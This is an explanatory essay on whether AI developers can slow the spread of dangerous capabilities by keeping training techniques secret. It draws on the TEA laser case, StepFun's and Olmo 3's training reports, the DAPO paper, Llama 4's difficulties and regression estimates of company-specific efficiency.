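# Engineering know-how as a bottleneck in AI: does withholding training techniques slow dangerous capabilities?

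## What it takes to train a large model, and the claim about know-how

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It produces text one small piece at a time. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network predicts the next piece of an existing text, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the piece that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can hold a conversation, write software and solve mathematical problems.

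People can also use the same abilities to cause harm. A dangerous capability is a fixed level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons development, at which serious harm becomes feasible. A few companies reach each new level first, and they publish little about how they did it. People disagree about what this secrecy achieves. It may delay other actors if they cannot train such models without the unpublished methods, but otherwise it mostly protects profits.

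### Inputs and stages

Three inputs go into a model: compute, data and methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, use the same division, with "algorithms" as their word for methods. Compute is the work that specialised chips do. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a simple rule:

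training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this rule to 809 models. Data means the text, code and other material the network trains on. Methods cover the network's design, the training run's settings, the software that synchronizes thousands of chips, and the data recipe. The data recipe is how developers choose, filter, mix, order and synthesize the training data.

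Training usually has three stages. The first, pretraining, typically takes most of the chip time. The network trains on an enormous body of text and becomes a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. At the leading companies, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on advanced AI. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the attempts automatically.

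The Allen Institute for AI published the training process for its Olmo 3 models in unusual detail, though the models are small by the standards of the leading companies. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters. Its initial pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule above, and took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. The team then trained two copies on 100 billion more tokens each and merged them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine days. The whole run lasted 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

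That sum corresponds to about 1.4 million chip-hours and leaves out the work of preparing the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 family's environmental impact, reports about 4.9 million more chip-hours, which the team used on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data for the later stages and to discard tasks the model already solved too often to learn from. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they refer to different chips and the synthetic data served more than one model, but they show that preparing the data took computing on the same scale as the training.

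The last nine days did not go smoothly either. The team ran each stage several times with different settings. One round of tests that needed about 18 hours took several days because the chip cluster was unstable. The team also lost at least one day in five of reinforcement learning to similar problems. Someone had to notice these faults, work out their cause and decide whether to restart.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

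Know-how is everything a team must know to turn chips and data into a capable model. Some of it is explicit knowledge, such as a formula, a setting or a piece of code that another team can follow. The best learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) is explicit once a team has found it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice or from colleagues and which documents do not fully convey. An engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail is mostly tacit. The same technique can involve both kinds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe may exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads.

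The standard example comes from physics. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after two years of military secrecy. The following year the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory, so money and materials were not the obstacle. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

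Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, a laboratory tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed.

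Some of this was deliberate. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. But the source laboratories also did not know which details mattered. One team passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which the receiving laboratory could not manage. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

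He does not claim that reading can never be enough, and he chose a new field and a visible piece of apparatus because they suited his argument. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced design, which he takes as a sign that reinvention was possible. Delays can also be much longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) describes Russian measurements on sapphire that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, an idea he credits to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi.

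The laser case carries over to AI only in part. A copied program is identical to the original, unlike a copied electrode, so code can hold much of what a laser builder knew only through practice. But code written for one cluster may run badly on another, and the days the Olmo 3 team lost look much like laboratory work. The balance between explicit and tacit knowledge matters for secrecy because a thief can copy explicit knowledge in minutes, while tacit knowledge tends to leave with an employee.

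### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits what an actor can build. Researchers compare actors with different shortages by their effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A technique's value is its compute factor, which is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to match the result without it.

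Suppose one actor can use 10²⁶ FLOP but has poor methods, with an efficiency of 1. Another can use only 10²⁵ FLOP but has methods ten times as efficient. Both have an effective compute of 10²⁶ and can build roughly equal models. If the better methods leak, the first actor's effective compute rises to 10²⁷, while the second gains nothing because it already had them. Ten times as many chips would give the second actor the same gain. Because the first is limited by know-how and the second by compute, secrecy about methods can hold back only an actor like the first.

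Real developers only roughly fit these types. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model. It guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for the comparable o1, but labels this figure speculative. The essay also judges that Grok 3 and 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were probably inefficient for their size. DeepSeek has "few chips" only in a relative sense, since analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

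The multiplication is also a simplification. Some methods save more at larger scales, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Compute also produces know-how, because developers learn which methods work by running experiments. Epoch AI notes that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. An actor short of chips is therefore slower to discover the methods others withhold, but it also has less use for a stolen training recipe if it cannot afford the run, though it might sell the recipe to somebody who can.

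### The claim as four conditions

The claim is that developers can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by withholding training techniques. This would work only if four conditions all hold.

1. The knowledge is needed. An actor with chips and data could not reach the dangerous capability with public methods at a price it can pay. This is false if published techniques suffice, or if the secret ones save so little compute that the actor can simply buy more chips.
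2. Few have it. This is false if many developers already use the technique, or if separate teams keep finding it within months of one another. One company's silence then takes nothing out of circulation.
3. It can be kept. This is false if the technique gets out through departing staff, conversation or theft, or if outsiders can infer it from the finished product.
4. Keeping it delays the actors who matter. This is false if those actors lack the chips to use the technique anyway, if they can get the capability by another route, or if the delay is too short for anybody to do something useful with it.

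These conditions may hold for one technique or actor and fail for another, and the relevant actors range from rival states to small criminal groups. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If everybody needs a technique, many teams are looking for it. An actor with ample chips has the most to gain from a secret method, but is also well placed to rediscover it by experiment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to keep secret. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, an idea simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

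A fixed level of capability is also different from the frontier, the best that anybody can build at a given time. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which suggests that secret methods have little effect on who leads. In the same data, however, the compute that major developers needed for a fixed, modest score on an exam-style test fell about fifty-fold, with shared and proprietary techniques contributing equally to the gain. A dangerous capability is a fixed level, so know-how could greatly affect who can afford to reach it later even if it has little effect on who reaches it first. Because a low exam score is a weak proxy for the ability to build a weapon, these findings support treating the two questions separately but do not yet answer either.

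It is hard to check whether only a few developers hold a given technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited, and accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify this.

### Techniques, finished models and the main positions

Withholding a training technique is different from withholding a finished model. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it immediately without doing any research. A technique has to be applied by training a model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but it can be reused in every model trained afterwards. A company can withhold one without the other. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally and published evaluation results a month later without releasing the model. Many developers instead release open weights, which anyone may download, but keep the data recipe to themselves.

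Developers can train a model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. A company that sells access to its model therefore gives competitors training material even if it never reveals its methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can speed the spread of capabilities from closed models, although it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing model to copy from. That limit does not hinder followers, the developers trying to match a capability that a leader already has. Keeping techniques secret may therefore delay followers very little while companies sell access to their models.

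Opinion divides roughly three ways. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the governance agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) want algorithmic secrets protected against theft and think governments and developers may have to restrict publication of the riskiest ones. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck doubts that the companies have "that much secret sauce" and estimates an insider's advantage at about two and a half months. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of it.

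These positions conflict less than they seem to. MIRI wants secrecy as one part of a plan to halt frontier development, alongside control of chips, and lists the importance of algorithmic secrets as an open question. Buck asks what an outsider would learn that helps make AI safe, which is a different question from what a rival would need to train a model. His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, but he concedes in a footnote that distillation probably makes the open-weight developers' methods look better than they are. Epoch AI's essay is about competition at the frontier, where a tenfold shortage of compute is a serious handicap. An actor aiming at a fixed capability that others passed two years ago may not need to close that gap.

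## The techniques that developers keep to themselves

The leading companies describe their training runs only in outline, so the best evidence of what a run requires comes from developers that publish more. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, is one of the fullest recent accounts. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters. Most of such a network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token, so only 11 billion parameters are used for any one token. With that count, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule puts pretraining at about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure for Olmo 3. In StepFun's own evaluation, the model matched leading closed models such as GPT-5.2.

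### Choosing the data

A developer has to decide which documents to keep, how to recognise near-copies, how much of each kind to include and when to change the mixture. StepFun built its own web crawler and gathered trillions of tokens from web pages and books. It then filtered the text in several stages, labelled it by site and subject, and removed duplicates. For program code, StepFun loosened a published filtering method to allow files that broke as many as six quality rules, to avoid losing too much variety.

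The mixture changed during the run. The first 14.6 trillion tokens covered a broad range of material, and the next 3 trillion gave more weight to code and to discussions in which programmers propose and review changes. A further 750 billion concentrated on long documents, reasoning and the use of software tools. For about half of that last stage, a fifth of the tokens came from the earlier material, to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

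StepFun made some of its training data itself. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, code, search and other fields, had them write answers, threw out answers with faults such as mixed languages, and trained the general model on the rest.

Another team can copy the order of these stages, the proportions and the six-violation rule, which are all explicit knowledge. It cannot get the crawler or the documents from a report, and the thresholds suit StepFun's documents, so a team with a different collection would have to test them again, which is slow. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter essay by a member of the team that built the Tülu 3 fine-tuning recipe at the Allen Institute for AI, counts data among the most useful and least glamorous parts of training. It lists people willing to keep working through tedious data experiments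 as the second bottleneck on training projects, after compute.

Meta has disclosed little about its models, even those whose weights it released. It stated that it trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* still scored Meta zero on whether it names its largest public datasets. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

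### From small runs to the large one

A company makes only a few large pretraining runs a year, so its engineers choose the design and settings on smaller models and hope that the choices also work on the large one. StepFun, for example, tested a change to attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Full attention covers the whole text and takes a lot of computation. StepFun wanted to limit three layers in every four to the most recent 512 tokens, which reduced the computation for attention by more than 60%. The average score after fine-tuning fell from 33.2 to 32.5, and a small change to the restricted layers raised it to 32.9.

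To measure differences that small, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model four times, once for each layout, on 1.4 trillion tokens each time. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the four runs together took roughly a twelfth as much compute as pretraining the final model. Anyone who reads the report can learn the result without repeating the runs.

Settings are harder than designs to carry over from small networks to large ones, because the best learning rate usually changes with size. Meta announced a technique called MetaP for Llama 4 and said that settings chosen with it transfer well across network sizes, batch sizes and amounts of data. VentureBeat's *Meta's answer to DeepSeek is here* explains that engineers can therefore experiment on small models instead of large ones, which saves a good deal of time and money. Meta gave only the technique's name and benefits,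 so rivals know that the problem can be solved but not how.

Fine-tuning works the same way on a smaller scale. According to Interconnects, the Tülu 3 team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, where a run took less than a day, and only a handful at 405 billion. The team, which had more than 20 authors, evaluated about a thousand versions over four to five months. The essay estimates that such new work costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work, and that two to four engineers could now apply the recipe. These are one practitioner's rough estimates for fine-tuning only, but they give an idea of how much a follower saves when a leader publishes its methods.

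Small runs can also mislead. In *Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) say, without naming a source, that OpenAI tested experimental models for GPT-4.5 on the company's private code, which the models were not supposed to have seen in training. The results looked very promising, but midway through the large run the team reportedly discovered that parts of this code were copies of public code, which the model had memorised. Engineers mostly learn to distrust good results through mistakes like this one, and that skill is hard to write down as a procedure.

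### Keeping the run stable

During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. It should fall smoothly, but in early experiments at StepFun it sometimes jumped and never recovered. The jumps were erratic, and the team could often avoid one by restarting from a nearby checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Simulations pointed to rounding errors in the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the corrections to the weights. One of its calculations used a number format that keeps few digits, and small errors occasionally added up to huge ones. The team switched that calculation to a more precise format, and the jumps stopped.

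Other faults did not show up in the measurements engineers normally check. Some experts died: their output shrank towards zero, although the router was still sending them tokens and the usual statistics looked healthy. In the deepest layers, the output of one or two experts grew so large that it risked exceeding what the chips could represent, while the loss hardly changed. Limiting those experts' weights only delayed the growth, but capping the values inside them worked. StepFun now recommends comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median, because the problem does not show up in the loss.

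With these measures, the loss curve for the main run shows a single brief spike. Each fix takes a few lines of code, so this too is explicit knowledge once someone writes it down. But finding the fixes took people who suspected a problem even though the loss curve looked normal. The next design will have faults that StepFun's report doesn't cover.

### Spreading the work over thousands of chips

StepFun used 4,096 chips. It split the model's layers and experts among different chips and had groups of chips process different text in parallel. The chips had to exchange results at every step, so a slow connection or an overloaded chip delayed all of them. Scheduling this traffic better cut the time per step by up to 5%, and changing how the chips shared the optimizer's work saved about another 5%.

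Even monitoring the run required engineering work. The cluster produced nearly six million measurements per step. Collecting them in the obvious way would have added several seconds to each step, roughly doubling its length, so the team wrote a separate system that cut the delay to about a tenth of a second. Without that system, the detailed monitoring that exposed the failing experts would have been too slow to use.

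StepFun built its training software on two public packages, PyTorch and Megatron-LM, so a newcomer does not start from nothing. But the improvements on top of them depend on the cluster. A traffic schedule designed for StepFun's network may do little on another one. Recovery from breakdowns also depends on which parts of the cluster fail and how quickly somebody notices. The Olmo 3 team lost days to its unstable cluster, and more published recipes would not have prevented that.

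### Reinforcement learning and its tasks

In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers quickly and another computes the updates to the weights. The two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over an answer of thousands of tokens, the differences add up and can wreck the training, especially in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference may send a token to a different expert. StepFun deals with this by discarding tokens and whole answers for which the two programs' probabilities differ too much.

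The developer also needs task environments, which are collections of problems with a way to score the model's attempts and any tools it may use. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Dwarkesh Patel observes that whole companies seem to build environments that teach models to use particular software, such as the messaging program Slack. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replies that his company wants a broad range of tasks so that the model generalises, and does not try to cover every skill. On that view, developers need a large and varied collection, which takes a long time to build and nobody could pass on in conversation.

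### A worked example: DAPO

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before answering. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities, objects that both developers concealed key details. When the researchers applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to the open model Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. Other groups also had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results.

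The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The algorithm then gives every answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Yu and colleagues found four weaknesses in this procedure and made a change to address each one.

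A program cut off answers that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as wrong, so the model could lose points for sound reasoning that ran too long. The team first excluded these answers from training. It later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually to −1 at 20,480.

GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% of its current value in either direction. The limit doesn't restrict a token that is already at 90%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual steps that had worked therefore became only slightly more likely, and the model's answers soon became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%.

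The standard method gives every answer the same weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers and was barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. The new version gives every token equal weight.

If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens with more and more problems as the model improves. The team discarded these problems and kept drawing new ones until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results.

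The team added the changes one at a time:

| Version | Points on AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + leave out cut-off answers | 36 | 6 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + equal weight for tokens | 42 | 1 |
| + discard uninformative problems | 50 | 8 |

The final version beat DeepSeek's 47 points in half as many training steps, but each step used more compute because discarding problems forces the model to write more answers. Yu and colleagues say that this hardly affected the total training time. The individual gains depend on the order in which the changes were added. Equal weighting, for example, might have added more or less than one point if it had come first. The team kept it mainly because it made training steadier.

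The result shows that a published algorithm can fall well short of what its developer achieved, and that the missing part can be small. All four changes fit into a few lines of mathematics. The result does not prove that DeepSeek used these four techniques and hid them, because DeepSeek may have had better problems to train on, or other tricks. The hard part was diagnosing what was going wrong, which the team did by tracking such things as answer length and the variety of the model's choices. The team concedes that even well-founded changes often failed to do what it expected, and that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones during training.

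Yu and colleagues released their code and 17,000 training problems, and the problems themselves contain know-how. Because checking formulas automatically is error-prone, the team used a language model to rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 was changed to ask for the sum 11 + 2 + 6, which is 19.

Discarding uninformative problems, which produced the largest single gain in the table, was not unique to ByteDance for long, if it ever was. When Meta announced Llama 4 a few weeks later, it also credited removing problems with zero advantage for gains in mathematics and coding, according to the passages collected in the notes *Llama 4*.

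### Llama 4: when chips were not enough

Meta released the two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 and held back the largest, Behemoth. The following month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers had struggled to improve Behemoth substantially, according to Nusca (2025), *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds, from the same report, that Meta feared the model would not live up to the company's earlier claims. Both accounts rest on that one report, which relied on people familiar with the matter.

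Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek, but it may not have had enough to lead the field. It trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips. A commenter in the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. But the commenter also points out that this was only 30% more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and thinks Meta should have used over 100,000 chips. Patel and colleagues likewise say that Mark Zuckerberg saw both talent and compute as Meta's weaknesses.

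The causes are not known for certain, but Patel and colleagues suggest four. The first is a form of attention that divides a text into blocks, so that the first token of each block cannot attend to anything before it, which harms long chains of reasoning. The second is that, partway through the run, Meta changed how the network assigned tokens to experts. The third is that Meta also switched mid-run from public web data to the output of its own crawler, which the team then struggled to clean and deduplicate. Fourth, they say that Meta adopted some design choices without testing them properly on smaller models, and that nobody decided between competing research directions.

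If this account is right, Meta did not know which published ideas work together in a large model, and it lacked the tests that would have exposed a bad combination early. Google had already published the original method of assigning tokens in 2022. Interconnects also suggests an organisational problem: teams can do good research and still fail to combine it in one model, and Meta may still have been looking for a way of working that would let it do so.

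The best evidence that methods held Meta back is how much it improved after changing them. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it rebuilt its pretraining over nine months and can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta extrapolated this estimate from a series of small models, and the gain includes whatever the whole field had learned in the meantime. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also found an improvement, scoring Maverick at 18 on its index and Muse Spark at 52, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Part of that difference comes from Muse Spark's ability to reason before it answers.

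### Amodei's view

Amodei had once spoken of secrets worth $100 million that amount to a few lines of code. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, host John Collison asked him how a company can keep a lead when its employees take such secrets home every evening. Amodei answered that some secrets are still like that, but that know-how and the ability to build complex things matter more as the field matures. He said simple ideas, such as an adjustment to the transformer, tend to become known or occur to somebody else before long. Techniques that are hard or tedious to implement are safer, because the knowledge is "more collective" and harder to leak. He added that leaks still happen and that Anthropic limits which employees learn what.

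Amodei has an interest in giving this answer, since a company whose advantage lies in its collective skill looks like a better investment than one whose advantage is a few short secrets. The answer is more consistent with his later conversation with Dwarkesh Patel than it first appears, because in both he values execution well above ideas. He tells Patel, restating a view he has held since 2017, that clever techniques do not matter very much and a few basic inputs do. But along with raw compute, those inputs include the quality and breadth of the data and the numerical stability of the training, both of which StepFun's engineers worked hard on.

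DAPO supports the first half of his claim. Its four techniques are simple, and an outside team worked them out within about two months of DeepSeek's paper. They also raised the score by 20 points, so a simple idea can be valuable while it stays secret.

StepFun's report fits less well with the second half. Its fixes took many people long engineering work, as he says, but most of them can be described in a paragraph, so anyone who stole the right internal document would have them too. Only the skill of finding the next fix is spread across many people in a way that protects it from theft.

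Llama 4 is the best support for his argument, if the analysts are right about the causes. Meta had money, tens of thousands of chips and many suitable published techniques, but it could not combine those techniques at the scale it wanted. It then tried to hire people who could. Patel and colleagues put its typical offer to researchers at $200 million over four years. It is unclear how much of Muse Spark's improvement came from what those recruits already knew, but Meta was evidently willing to pay for know-how that it could not find in published papers.

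## How much know-how is worth, measured in computing power

Meta claims it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, which is a compute factor of more than ten. A developer can measure such a factor by training one series of small models with the new methods and another with the old ones, then plotting each series' performance against training compute. If the old methods need 10²² FLOP to reach a score that the new ones reach with 10²¹, the factor is ten.

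Outsiders cannot run this experiment on methods they have never seen. They can only compare finished models, which differ in size, age and maker, and try to separate the effects of these differences statistically.

### From exam scores to compute factors

Mertens and colleagues did this for their 809 models, which came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrected them for lucky guesses. Because no score can pass 100%, extra compute adds fewer and fewer points near the top. They therefore converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which have no ceiling: 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. Then they fitted one equation to all the models:

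log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures techniques that the whole field shares. The company effect is the same for all of a company's models, whenever they were released, and is the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The remainder is whatever makes a model better or worse than expected from its size, release date and company.

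A tenfold increase in compute raises the logarithm by 1 and so adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50% to 69%. Suppose a company's models come out 0.79 higher than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Its methods then do as much for the score as ten times the compute would, so its compute factor is 10. In general:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

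For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, the effect is 0.692. Dividing by the unrounded coefficient, 0.789, gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. So matching a late-2024 score with the shared methods of early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times the compute. But the effect for the middle period is 0.702, which would mean that shared progress stopped after mid-2024. That is hard to believe. Either the estimate is rough or companies kept later improvements to themselves.

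The company effects convert in the same way, with small developers as the point of comparison:

| Company | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
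| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

The factors are least certain for the companies whose secrets are of most interest. OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error of its estimated effect, and the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significantly different from zero. By the published coefficients, OpenAI's methods are 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. A separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers gives a similar ratio of 4.2, but in both regressions OpenAI's standard error is larger than the difference between the two companies.

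Models from a single company also differ widely. After allowing for compute, date and maker, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do poorly on a general exam, and some may be luck. The spread also means that a company with good methods does not get the same benefit from them every time. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and company effects for 14%, while 47% is unexplained.

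### Why compute dominates at the frontier

In the first period the best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. In the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with an estimated 4 × 10²⁷, or 5,000 times as much. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between OpenAI's methods and Meta's. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its size and maker would predict, which subtracts 1.3. Their 80–90% figure comes from applying the same method to each model separately, which attributes 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

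A factor of 7.5 is much smaller than a 5,000-fold increase in compute, but few actors outside the leading companies can achieve an increase anywhere near 5,000-fold.

For a fixed score of 15% on the exam, however, the training compute that major developers needed fell about fiftyfold. Google's Flan-UL2, the first of their models to reach that score, used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which had the smallest training run of those that reached it by the end of the study period, used 2.5 × 10²¹. Shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and company effects added 0.8, which together offset the loss of 1.4 from the smaller training run. With small developers included, the compute needed fell close to 8,000-fold, though Mertens and colleagues do not publish the details of that result.

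### Weak points in the data

The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because training compute does not include the computation these models use to answer. When those models were added, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The results therefore hardly cover the reinforcement-learning techniques developers now rely on, such as those in DAPO.

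The figures for closed models are also guesses. For the large ones, Mertens and colleagues found only one source of parameter and token counts, the website LifeArchitect.AI, which estimates them. A reader commenting on Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of the figure in the regression. With that number and the same coefficient, compute would contribute 1.9 to the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9, and would still be the largest factor, but by a smaller margin.

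Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on these estimates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek's V3, and compute again contributes more than shared progress, 1.5 against 0.7. But this result depends on a figure of 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3, about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The figure is probably so high because the calculation used all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for any one token. With Epoch AI's figure, the contribution of compute falls to about 0.55, below that of shared progress, and V3 becomes sixteen times as efficient as it appears in the regression. This way of counting may partly explain DeepSeek's low place in the table.

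The main result comes from a single exam. On a second test, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress is a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the spread within companies grows from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still explains about three quarters of performance at the frontier. The value of a technique evidently depends on the ability being measured, and nobody has published such a regression for cyberattack or weapons development.

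Finally, Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models, the stronger models used in distillation, as part of the "secret sauce". Microsoft trained its best-known small models, the Phi series, largely on synthetic text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs, and the count of 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP appears to cover only that training. Part of the 61-fold advantage therefore comes from access to a stronger model, so a thief would need that model as well as the documents to get the full advantage.

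### How fast the required compute falls

A follower may not need a leader's secret if other improvements soon bring the cost down anyway. The speed of this fall is therefore as important as the value of any one technique, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten. Anson Ho reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). They include a 2024 paper that he co-wrote, which covers pretraining only, a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and two methods from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper with Ho as first author. The highest come from MIRI's Scher:

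| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct method | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, median across score levels | 16× | 2–30,000× |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | |

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the required compute fell threefold each year, the capability would take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, which few organisations could afford. If it fell tenfold each year, the capability would take 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Olmo 3 team used for pretraining.

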